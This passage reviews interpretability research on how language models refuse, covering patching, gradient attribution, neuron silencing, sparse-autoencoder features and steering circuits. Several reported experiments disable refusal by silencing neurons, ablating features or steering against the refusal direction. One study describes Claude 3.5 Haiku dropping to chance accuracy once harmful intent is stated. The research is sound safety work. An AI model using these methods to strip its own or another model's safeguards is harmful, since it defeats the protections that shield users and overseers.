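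| Model | Blocked, harmful into harmless | Blocked, harmless into harmful | Refusals of harmless requests | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | No clear effect to block | 11 → 24 → 14 | 8 → 10 → 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 69% | 11 → 39 → 14 | 7 → 16 → 11 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 82% | 87% | 14 → 58 → 16 | 4 → 22 → 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19% | 11% | 29 → 29 → 31 | 2 → 2 → 3 |

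In Gemma, patching attention made the model refuse 44 more harmless requests, and restoring four MLP layers reversed 42 of these refusals. Qwen3.5-9B was a clear exception, as the attention patch did not change its answers and little of the patch's internal effect passed through the chosen MLPs. The patches also changed behaviour very little in Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma when reasoning was switched on.

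Restoring any part of a network to its clean state might weaken a patch's effect, whatever that part does. Weng and colleagues therefore ran two controls in the first three models. In one, they restored attention outputs instead of MLP outputs at the same later layers, using 50 pairs that they had not used to choose the layers. Restoring MLP outputs removed 26.5% of the effect in Llama, 79.4% in Qwen3 and 82.8% in Gemma. Restoring attention outputs removed 19.2% in Gemma and increased the effect in Llama and Qwen3. This is strong evidence that the type of component matters.

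In the other control, the team restored an equal number of randomly chosen later MLP layers. In Qwen3, the selected layers blocked 65% and 69% of the effect in the two directions, while the random ones blocked 30% in both. In Gemma, the selected layers blocked 82% and 87%, and the random ones 74% and 84%. In Llama, the selected layers blocked 64% and the random ones 49%, but three of the five random layers were also in the selected set. The evidence that later MLPs transmit the signal is therefore stronger than the evidence that particular MLP layers do, especially in Gemma.

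The blocked share also has a limited meaning. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, distinguish a component's total effect, with later parts free to respond, from its effect with a later part held at its clean output. $T$ is the first kind and $R$ the second. They also show that neither measurement reveals whether the later part would have the same effect if the earlier one had not changed. Answering that requires all four combinations of an earlier output $u$ and a later output $v$, where 0 stands for the clean output:

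$$E(u) = Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0), \qquad T_C = E(u) - E(0)$$

$Y$ is the score, and $E(u)$ is the later part's effect when the earlier output is $u$. If changing the earlier output doesn't change that effect, $T_C$ is zero and the two effects add. Weng and colleagues did three runs but left out $Y(0, v)$, in which attention stays clean and the MLP outputs are set to the values they had after the patch. If those outputs alone produced most of the shift, it would confirm that the MLPs can transmit the signal without help from the patched attention layers. Kadu and colleagues ran all four combinations on pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. The combined effect typically differed from the sum of the two effects by only 2.6% of the later head's usual effect, although the difference was much larger in some cases. That result covers one old model and a task about names, so it gives little reason to expect the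 same for refusal.

### Where the two accounts agree and differ

Both accounts separate detecting a sensitive or harmful request from refusing it, and place detection earlier. The layers match fairly well in Qwen3-8B, which both studies examined. Frank finds the detection signal at layers 15 and 16, the gate at layer 17 and the main amplifiers at layers 22 and 23. In the controlled version of their test, Weng and colleagues patched attention at layers 16 to 19 and restored MLPs at layers 20 to 23. Both studies also found that a component can matter for refusal while contributing little to the refusal output directly.

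Frank disagrees with Weng and colleagues about what happens after detection. In Frank's account, later attention heads strengthen the signal, and MLPs supply about 23% of the output attribution on the varied political prompts. Weng and colleagues attribute most refusal writing to MLPs. Part of the disagreement comes from the measurements. Frank's MLP share rises to about 61% on prompts about a single topic, and some MLP layers had larger effects than the gate in a separate test. Frank did not break the MLPs down any further, so the account centred on heads is incomplete but compatible with a role for MLPs.

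The controlled restoration test provides evidence about the amplifiers' role because its upstream patch in Qwen3-8B included the layer of Frank's gate, and the later layers included those of the main amplifiers. If the amplifier heads carried most of the signal, restoring attention in the later layers should have blocked much of the patch's effect. Instead, it increased the effect by about 35%, while restoring the MLPs removed 79%. The MLPs therefore appear to be the more important route for refusal of harmful requests in this model. The test did not cover political prompts, so it does not refute Frank's account of them. Restoring a whole attention layer also resets both the heads that promote refusal and those that oppose it, so their effects may cancel.

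Chu and colleagues found independent evidence for a connection between attention heads. They exchanged only the outputs of heads that detect harmful words and measured how much the heads that promote refusal then contributed. In five of six models, the exchange accounted for 20% to 35% of the difference between harmful and neutral prompts in one direction and 39% to 71% in the other. Routes through attention heads and MLPs can coexist, and the balance may depend on the model's training, since Nguyen and colleagues found refusal circuits in which MLPs dominate. A more direct comparison would patch only Frank's gate on harmful prompts, then restore the later amplifier heads and the later MLPs in separate runs.

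## Searching neurons, connections and learned features

Exact patching was too slow for Frank to test every attention head in Qwen3-8B, and models have far more neurons and connections than heads. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, an older Google DeepMind model, because every neuron has a separate value at each token position. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads but 32,491 connections between its components. Researchers therefore use a fast approximation to estimate every part's effect, then patch the highest-ranked parts exactly.

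### Estimating an effect from a slope

Let $a$ be a component's activation on the harmful prompt and $a'$ its activation on the matched harmless prompt. Let $M(a)$ be the refusal score as a function of this one activation, with the prompt held fixed. Exact patching measures the effect $\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$. For a small enough change, a curve is close to a straight line, so the slope at $a$ predicts the score at $a'$:

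$$M(a') \approx M(a) + (a'-a)\cdot\nabla_a M(a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat\Delta = (a'-a)\cdot\nabla_a M(a)$$

The estimated effect of a patch is the change in activation times the gradient, which is how much the score changes per unit change in the activation. If patching lowers an activation from 5 to 3 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is −0.8.

Researchers call this method *attribution patching*. It needs little compute because one backward pass, the calculation that developers also use in training, gives the gradient for every activation in the network. Two ordinary forward passes supply the activations on the two prompts. Three passes therefore score every component for one pair, and Frank's 120 pairs would need 360 passes instead of hundreds of thousands.

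Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to connections, or edges. An edge runs from an earlier component $u$ to a later component $v$. Patching it replaces $u$'s output only in what $v$ reads, while all other components still read the original. The estimate for this *edge attribution patching* (EAP) is:

$$\hat\Delta(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\nabla_{v} M$$

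Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the two prompts, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient with respect to $v$'s input. All edges into $v$ share this gradient, so scoring them takes no extra passes.

### When the slope misleads

Suppose a component raises the refusal score by 4 points per unit of activation up to an activation of 2, and has no further effect above that. Its activation is 6 on the harmful prompt and 0 on the harmless one, so patching in the harmless value lowers the score by 8. The gradient at 6 is 0, so the gradient-based estimate of the change is also 0, and a search using it would rank this component among the least important in the model. Using the gradient from the harmless run, which is 4, overestimates the change as 24.

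Averaging the slope along the way from one value to the other solves the problem:

$$M(a') - M(a) = (a'-a)\int_0^1 M'\big(a + t(a'-a)\big)\,dt$$

In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average over a few points. The table shows what this does in the example.

| Method | Estimated change in score |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | −8 |
| Gradient at the harmful value | 0 |
| Gradient at the harmless value | −24 |
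| Average over 5 points (1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8, 6) | −4.8 |
| Average over 5 midpoints (0.6, 1.8, 3, 4.2, 5.4) | −9.6 |
| Average over 100 points | −7.9 |

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this averaging with EAP and called the result EAP-IG, for integrated gradients. They blend the two prompts' token vectors, $x$ for the harmful prompt and $x'$ for the harmless one, in $m$ steps and average the gradients from the blended runs:

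$$\hat\Delta_{\mathrm{IG}}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{v} M\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\Big)$$

Five steps were enough in their tests, so the method still needs little compute. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), which uses EAP-IG to study refusal, takes the gradients at midpoints because the error then shrinks faster as steps are added. Blending requires prompts that match token by token (*Beyond Patching*, 2026), so the constraints on matched pairs also apply to this method.

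EAP-IG also differs from the toy calculation in that blending the prompts changes every activation in the network at once. A patch changes only one, so the average need not equal the patch's effect, even with thousands of steps. One variant blends the activations instead, but it has to repeat the procedure for each layer. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of circuit-finding methods, calls this variant EAP-IG-activations.

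The plain gradient fails with one common score, the distance between the patched model's next-token probabilities and the original's. Before any patch, this distance is zero, its minimum, so every gradient is zero and every component appears irrelevant. EAP-IG avoids this problem because the blended runs differ from the original.

### Why the shortlist still needs exact patching

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They judged each circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the full model's effect that remains when every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the other prompt. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuit reproduced none of the behaviour until it included 1,000 edges. EAP gave a low score to the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, which the other methods ranked highly. On the task of identifying who receives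 something, EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while exact patching passed 0.8. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with exact effects on every task, better than EAP's, but its errors were not consistently smaller.

Besides flat curves, Kramár and colleagues found that errors also arise when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4, so the total is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, as −5, the estimated total is 0. Their improved method recalculates attention weights exactly. It also repeats the backward pass with one layer's gradient blocked at a time, which disrupts such cancellations.

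Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the way later layers respond to the patch, rather than to the patched component itself. They correct the estimate using the curve's bend, for which they need a matrix of second derivatives, $H$. With $\delta = a'-a$:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla_a M\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

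The next table gives the average error on the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of effects. The last column is for a method that divides the patch into five smaller steps and corrects each one.

| Model and task | Plain gradient | One correction | Five corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
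| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well on names in GPT-2 and Llama but hardly helps with facts, and in Pythia a single correction doubled the error. It would not help with the toy component either, because it relies on curvature and that component's curve is flat. In GPT-2, one head had the seventh-largest real effect but ranked 27th by plain gradient, and the correction raised it only to 12th.

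Exact patching of the highest-ranked parts can rule out those whose effects the gradient method overestimated, but it cannot recover a part that was never shortlisted. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random groups of the remaining parts, where a large effect shows that the search missed something. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) also use exact patches to correct the other estimates. On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign, so they patch a small representative sample and shift all the unpatched estimates by the sample's median error. With the same computing time, this lowered the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26% compared with using every exact patch on the highest-ranked neurons.

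Gradient estimates can also be accurate in one model and inaccurate in another. In one of the robot-control models in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), they had no significant correlation with exact patching ($r$ = 0.09). The other accuracy tests in this section used short completions about names, facts, numbers and grammar rather than refusals. Anyone who uses gradients to screen for refusal components therefore needs to check a sample of components with exact patching in the same model, including some with low scores.

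### Neurons that respond differently to harmful prompts

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, dropped the gradient altogether. Their *contrastive neuron attribution* scores each MLP neuron by the difference between its average activation on harmful prompts, $\mathcal{P}^+$, and on harmless ones, $\mathcal{P}^-$:

$$\delta_j = \operatorname*{mean}_{x\in\mathcal{P}^+} a_j(x) - \operatorname*{mean}_{x\in\mathcal{P}^-} a_j(x)$$

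They selected the 0.1% of neurons with the largest activation differences, after excluding neurons that are highly active on almost any prompt. Attribution patching would also multiply each difference by a gradient to estimate its effect on the output. Without the gradient, the score measures only how strongly a neuron responds to the contrast, so all the causal evidence comes from silencing the selected neurons afterwards.

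| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after silencing 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90% | 34% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 8% |

Refusal rates fell in all eight models, and by more than half in six. In related tests with neurons chosen from fewer prompts, general-knowledge accuracy stayed within one point of the original on average, and the text did not become repetitive. A judge model also rated how far the answers complied with the harmful requests. These ratings changed by an average of 6% in the Llama models and 31% in the Qwen models, less than the refusal rates did, so many answers that no longer counted as refusals may have contained little of what the prompt asked for.

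The unmodified Llama-3.2-1B refused 90% of prompts in this test but 43% in the related tests. The scoring or the test conditions must have differed, so refusal rates from the two sets of tests are not comparable. Herring and colleagues attribute such differences to the smaller set of prompts used to find the neurons, but that choice cannot affect a model whose neurons have not been changed.

Herring and colleagues mainly compared silencing neurons with steering the residual stream, which damaged the text much more at full strength. To show that these particular neurons matter, they would also need to silence the same number of random neurons in the same layers. In Chen and colleagues' earlier experiments on safety neurons, random neurons from the same layers had no effect, so a similar result is plausible here.

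The team also searched the base versions of the models and found neurons with similar differences in the late layers. Silencing these neurons changed the content of answers but did not clearly change refusal. The team concludes that fine-tuning turns an existing distinction into a mechanism for refusing, which agrees with Weng and colleagues' comparison of base and trained models. The silencing test adds little support for this conclusion, though, because seven of the eight base models refused at most about 20% of the prompts even before silencing.

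### An audit of methods for ranking neurons

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested whether rankings of this kind identify parts that matter causally. The unit they tested is a row of a weight matrix, which produces one number in a layer's output. Setting the row to zero makes that number zero. In the matrices that feed an MLP's neurons, each row corresponds to one neuron.

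The first test measured general language ability. If a ranking is valid, removing the lowest-ranked rows should do little harm. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, measured by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The second column shows how closely a ranking based on 8 texts matches one based on 128.

| Ranking method | Rank correlation | Perplexity without the bottom 30% | Perplexity without the top 30% |
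|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size times activation | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.4 million |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 | 8.3 million |
| Last two combined | 0.945 | 66 | 1.5 million |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the layers, dividing the output score among the parts that contributed to it. The two most stable rankings were the least valid, since removing the rows they ranked as least important broke the model. A method can consistently measure something that has little to do with a row's importance, such as how active the row is. Getting the same list when a search is repeated on new data is therefore weak evidence that the list is right.

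To make the model refuse more, the team looked for rows that push it towards compliance more strongly on harmful prompts than on matched harmless ones, and set them to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, choosing rows with either of the two attribution methods, or with both combined, raised the refusal rate for prompts about hate and crime to between 82% and 95%, while refusal of the matched harmless prompts stayed at or below 8%. Ranking rows by average activation instead cut refusal of hateful requests from 49% to 12%.

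The key control removes the same number of rows from each layer but chooses them at random. The team drew three random sets for each type of request and compared them with the rows LRP selected.

| Type of harmful request | Refusal, selected rows removed | Refusal, random rows removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% |
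| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The random rows failed in every category, so choosing the right layers is not enough. The comparison somewhat favours the selected rows, because the team tuned the edit's strength for them and reused it for the random ones, but that can't explain a gap of at least 45 points. The medical and legal results also required removing about 10% of the rows, after which the model could no longer solve school mathematics problems. Even the hate and crime edits lowered accuracy on these problems by 22 to 34 percentage points, and refusal of harmless requests that sound alarming rose from 30% to between 57% and 88% on a harder benchmark.

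Edits based on LRP and integrated gradients both installed refusal but used largely different rows. In all four models tested, only 3% to 6% of the rows in either method's top 1% appeared in both lists. Eswar and colleagues infer that many different sets of rows are sufficient for refusal, but they do not claim that any one set is necessary. Their edit also removes rows that favour compliance, so it does not identify the rows that produce refusal in the unedited model. A selection of rows can pass the matched control and support a working edit without showing how the unedited model refuses.

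Integrated gradients gave higher refusal rates than the other method in 9 of 10 comparisons on the two smallest Llama models, but the two methods split the comparisons evenly on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Some researchers train a mask to select components instead of ranking them, an approach that belongs with editing methods.

### Learned features

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and a single concept can involve many neurons. The *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) that Joad and colleagues used are meant to provide better units. Researchers train these small networks to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Mood Matters* (2026) gives the standard definition, for an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers:

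$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step turns $x$ into a list $f$ of far more than $n$ feature strengths, and the function $\sigma$ keeps most of them at zero. The second step rebuilds the activation by multiplying each dictionary direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by its feature's strength and adding the results. Training penalises poor reconstruction and a large number of active features.

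To ablate a set of features $S$, researchers subtract their share and leave everything else in place, including whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct:

$$\tilde x = x - \sum_{i\in S} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Ablating a learned feature resembles directional ablation, but it changes the activation only where the feature is active. Attribution patching also works for features, using the feature's strength in place of the activation. According to a post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, two features can be active on the same prompt while only one of them affects the output.

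Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for refusal features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Attribution patching alone performed poorly because it ranks features by their effect on the first answer token, which many features affect for reasons unrelated to refusal. The team got better results by first restricting the search to features whose directions were close to the refusal direction. They chose these features on the same prompts they used for testing, so the results don't show how well the selection generalises to other prompts.

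They then repeated the search for seven categories of harm. Seven features in Gemma and 10 in Llama appeared in every category, while others appeared in only some. Intervening on the shared features affected refusal more than intervening on the category-specific ones, even within the category the specific features came from. Suppressing features for harmful content also weakened downstream refusal features. The suppression rate was 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for random features. This supports Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal and adds evidence that harmfulness drives refusal.

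### Features that become active when others are removed

*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) looked for small sets of features whose removal ends refusal in the same two models. Across 861 harmful prompts, the search found 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Removing the set found for each prompt ended refusal in 70% of cases in Llama and 33% in Gemma.

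Many of the selected features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on the prompts the search had selected them for. Leaving these features out of the ablation reduced the number of successes from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though subtracting a feature with a strength of zero should have no effect.

Prakash and colleagues conclude that the silent features are backups. Removing the active features changes what later layers receive, which switches on other features that can also produce refusal. The model answers only if the ablation covers both groups. In the first section's toy models, this corresponds to the wiring where B backs up A. The fall in successes alone does not rule out a simpler explanation, that some of these features become active only once the model starts writing its answer. Comparing the features' activity during the answer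 with and without the first ablation would help distinguish the two explanations.

Scoring each feature in the intact model, whether with gradients or exact patching, cannot find such backups, because a backup's strength is zero on the unmodified harmful run and removing it has no effect. The team instead pruned a large set of candidates while all of them were ablated together, then trained a separate model of how features interact to look for more. Li and colleagues address the same problem by silencing neurons in repeated rounds.

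The dictionary may affect how much redundancy a study finds. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to only one token (a word or word fragment), for which the expected effect of ablation is clear. Ablating such a feature usually made the model less likely to produce that token, but the size and persistence of the effect depended more on the autoencoder family than on the model's size. With the LlamaScope family, the token returned to near its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. Prakash and colleagues used LlamaScope for Llama and a different family, GemmaScope, for Gemma, so differences between their results for the two models may partly reflect the dictionaries.

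### One feature that changes answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A model can also refuse by giving a wrong answer. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, 129 questions, each with two possible answers. It answered them all correctly. When the team added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing.

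In 93% of cases, a feature that normally marks correct answers was still more active on the correct option, so the model generally still represented which answer was right. But the attention heads that normally select the answer no longer attended to it reliably. This ruled out the possibility that the heads still selected the right option and a later layer reversed the choice.

An attention head weights an earlier token by comparing a *query* from the current token with a *key* from the earlier one. The team calculated how pairs of features affect this comparison. One query feature, which is active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative, had a strongly negative interaction with keys that signal harm, 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. Its interaction with the feature for correct answers was negligible. The harm signal therefore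 seems to lower the heads' attention to the correct option until the two options receive similar weight, which fits an accuracy close to chance.

Steering against this one feature restored accuracy to 93%. Goel and colleagues got the same result by changing only the queries of some heads in the middle layers, which is strong evidence that the effect depends on attention. Steering against the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably restore accuracy, but strengthening it on the incorrect option raised accuracy to 81%. They suggest that many layers may contribute to how the model assesses harm, which would explain why weakening one feature is not enough.

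This is the most detailed route from a harm signal to a changed answer in any of these feature studies. It also shows what features add to a search for heads, since patching might have identified the same heads but not the signal that disrupts them. However, Goel and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. The random pairs control for the strength of the interaction but not for the steering, and a two-choice question is much simpler than an open request. Outside researchers also cannot repeat the experiment because Claude's weights are private.

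### Refusals that become deflections

Most of these studies classify each answer as a refusal or not. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, added a category for deflection, in which the model changes the subject or reframes the request without openly declining. They tested Gemma-2-9B on harmful requests and on questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt. For each type, they ablated the 250 features most associated with it at one layer, and a judge model classified the answers to 20 prompts.

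| Prompts and layer | Refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, layer 20 | 100% → 70% | 0% → 5% | 0% → 25% |
| Harmful, layer 31 | 100% → 75% | 0% → 15% | 0% → 10% |
| About the model, layer 20 | 65% → 40% | 35% → 50% | 0% → 10% |
| About the model, layer 31 | 65% → 50% | 35% → 40% | 0% → 10% |

Ablation often replaced refusals with deflections, but the pattern depended on the prompt and the layer. It was clearest at layer 20 on questions about the model, where refusals fell by 25 percentage points and deflections accounted for 15 of those points. On harmful requests at the same layer, most of the lost refusals became responses other than deflections. At layer 31, many became third-person warnings, such as a statement that the request is dangerous. Each prompt counts for 5 percentage points, so the smaller differences could easily be chance.

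The choice of score changed the conclusion. For questions about the model, ablating the selected features at layer 20 lowered the refusal rate from 100% to 35%, as measured by a search for refusal phrases. But the judge's compliance score rose by only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 5, with an interval that includes zero. The model still deflected questions after the edit, but without the usual refusal wording, so a phrase search would count these deflections as successes. Ablating random features did not change refusal rates, so the change in wording was specific to the selected features.

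### Choosing what to search

| Unit | Number of candidates | Cost of the search | Precision | Trained dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 1,152 in Qwen3-8B | Exact patching is possible on a few pairs of prompts | Low, since one head can do several jobs | Not needed |
| Neurons | About a million in a model of modest size | Needs a gradient or activation screen | Higher, but one neuron may respond to several things | Not needed |
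| Edges | 32,491 in GPT-2 small | Needs a gradient screen | Shows which part reads from which, but not what passes between them | Not needed |
| Learned features | About 16,000 at one layer in Khindkar and Povarova's dictionary | Needs a screen, plus the cost of training the dictionary | Closest to single concepts, when the dictionary is good | Needed |

Attention heads are the safest place to start because a researcher can check every estimate against an exact patch, at least on a few prompts. Neurons allow smaller edits, but the audit shows that several selections of neurons can produce the same result. Edges are useful when a study claims that one component drives another, as Frank does for the gate and its amplifiers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) instead applies EAP-IG to whole components, which gives a shorter list but doesn't show which components drive others.

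Features give the most readable account of a mechanism, but they are the only one of these units that can miss part of the activation. Goel and colleagues found that the part their dictionary failed to reconstruct also interacted with the feature they steered. Feature labels can also mislead, because they are hypotheses about what a feature represents, and only an intervention can show what the feature does. Most of the features that Prakash and colleagues selected in their pruning step had labels related to programming or punctuation, either because the labels came from unsuitable texts or because the features carry general grammatical structure.

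## Does steering along a direction use the model's own refusal circuit?

A search for components identifies parts of the model, whereas steering shows only that a push along one direction changes behaviour. Steering may therefore not work through the circuit that normally produces refusals. The push might act through components that play no part in ordinary refusals, or the direction might capture only a fraction of the state that produces them. In either case, a map drawn from steered runs would mislead anyone who used it to monitor or repair the unmodified model.

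### How an intervention can succeed by an unnatural route

Suppose an activation holds two numbers. The first is 4 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, but no later component reads it. The second is 0 on every ordinary prompt, and later components would react strongly if it moved. Copying the whole harmful activation (4, 0) into the harmless run changes only the first number, so the output stays the same. Now patch only the part that lies along the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations differ by $\Delta = (4, 0)$, and the patch adds:

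$$v\,(v^\top \Delta) = \tfrac{4}{\sqrt 2}\,v = (2,\ 2)$$

The second number rises to 2, a value neither prompt produces, and the output changes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) described this illusion. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term *hidden pathway* for any part of a network that is inactive on normal inputs but affects behaviour under an intervention.

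Comparing the patch with a patch of the whole activation can expose the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) re-examines a real example in which patching along a direction in an MLP layer's output lowered the score by 46.7%, while the figure for patching the entire output was −8%. A larger effect along the direction suggests the problem but doesn't prove it, because a direction that the original study had validated also had a larger effect than the whole-activation patch.

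Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily interventions find such pathways. In four models, they planted pathways that were inactive on every test prompt, then tried to change the models' choice of pronoun or verb form. When they trained a direction to change the pronoun, the more detectable kinds of planted pathway produced most of the effect in 81% to 100% of successful interventions. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the figure was about 30% on verb forms for directions barred from the part of the activation that normally carries the answer. Checking for neurons outside their normal range can miss pathways whose neurons all stay within it.

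A difference-in-means direction is less likely than a trained direction to bypass the model's own refusal circuit, because nobody optimises it to change the output. Choosing the best of many candidates by their effect on refusal still optimises for that change to some extent.

Steering can also work because the vector is unnaturally large. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered Qwen towards putting verbs in the past tense and Llama towards translating into Spanish. Their vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical natural change at that layer, and produced 54% and 82% of the effect of patching all later layers. Shrinking the vectors to natural size reduced this to under 2%. Patching that single layer with the model's own activation from a correct run did almost nothing. These were two selected tasks,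 neither about safety. The concern is smaller for refusal because Arditi and colleagues added the direction at its natural length, which is the difference between the two average activations.

### Two circuits around one direction

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tested this question directly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for refusal and for sycophancy. They measured the activation's value along the direction at a point in the middle of the network. This value, the *coordinate*, is a single number at each token, $z_v = v^\top h$. They then searched for two sets of connections. The *reconstruction circuit* lies before that point and builds the coordinate. The *transmission circuit* lies after it and carries the effect of a push along the direction to the words the model writes.

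Each search compares a clean run with a corrupted one and ranks edges with EAP-IG, the gradient method from the previous section.

| Circuit for refusal | Clean run | Corrupted run | What the circuit must reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Harmful prompt, model unchanged | Same prompt, direction removed at every layer | The coordinate at layer 15 |
| Transmission | Steered model | Unsteered model | The steered model's preferred next tokens |

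The team measures each circuit's faithfulness by keeping only its edges at their clean values, and its necessity by corrupting only those edges. They call a circuit faithful if it reproduces at least 85% of the difference between the two runs.

### Refusal: rebuilding and restoring one value

On 64 held-out harmful prompts, keeping only 699 of 260,956 candidate edges (0.27%) intact recovered 98.8% of the refusal coordinate's value. Ablating only those edges removed 93.9% of it. The edges form complete paths from the start of the network to layer 15.

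Rebuilding the coordinate is useful only if refusal depends on it. The team tested whether it does with a different set of edges, the 3,000 highest-ranked, which need not form complete paths. They ablated these edges, then restored the coordinate at each prompt token and left the rest of the damaged state unchanged. They scored the result by the log-odds that the first answer token begins a refusal.

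| Condition | Refusal log-odds |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 4.943 |
| Random sets of equal size ablated (three sets) | 4.55 to 4.70 |
| Selected edges ablated | −9.734 |
| Selected edges ablated, coordinate restored | 4.099 |
| Selected edges ablated, whole layer-15 state restored | 4.943 |

The share of the loss that the coordinate recovers is:

$$\frac{4.099 - (-9.734)}{4.943 - (-9.734)} = \frac{13.833}{14.677} = 94.2\%$$

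The 95% interval runs from 90.7% to 97.6%. The last row of the table checks the set-up: every ablated edge lies before layer 15, so restoring the whole state there should undo the ablation's effect. Restoring the coordinate is a harder test here than in Foo and Lee's experiment on audio models, which removed only the direction. The ablation here could also disturb the rest of the state, but restoring the coordinate still brought refusal back.

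A further comparison suggests that the rest of the state also contributes. Removing the direction at layer 15 and leaving everything else intact lowers the log-odds to −4.064. Damaging the rest of the state therefore lowers the log-odds by about 0.8 when the coordinate is present (4.943 to 4.099) but by about 5.7 when it is absent (−4.064 to −9.734), as would be expected if the rest of the state were a partial backup. The comparison is rough because ablating the edges may not bring the coordinate exactly to zero.

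The model's full answers agree with the first half of the result. It refused 93.8% of the 64 prompts normally, 95.3% with only the 3,000 edges intact, and 20.3% with those edges ablated. The evidence for the restoration comes only from the first-token score.

The team acknowledges a more basic limit. They created the corrupted run by removing the direction by hand, so the reconstruction circuit shows how the coordinate recovers from that removal. Other edges may be involved when a harmful prompt first forms the coordinate. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) offers some evidence from changing the prompt itself. Questioning a proposition lowered the reading along a refusal direction in 99 of 105 samples. In 13 selected cases, adding back the lost displacement along that direction restored refusal 11 times, while a displacement of equal size in a random direction restored it once.

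### From the direction to the answer

The transmission circuit for refusal has 8,000 edges, 4.1% of the candidate edges after the checkpoint. The team steered against refusal at every token, including newly generated ones, and controlled which edges could transmit the steering effect.

| Edges that carry the steering | Refusals out of 64 |
|---|---|
| None (no steering) | 63 |
| All | 2 |
| Only the selected edges | 6 |
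| Only a matched random set | 63 |
| All except the selected edges | 63 |
| All except the random set | 5 |

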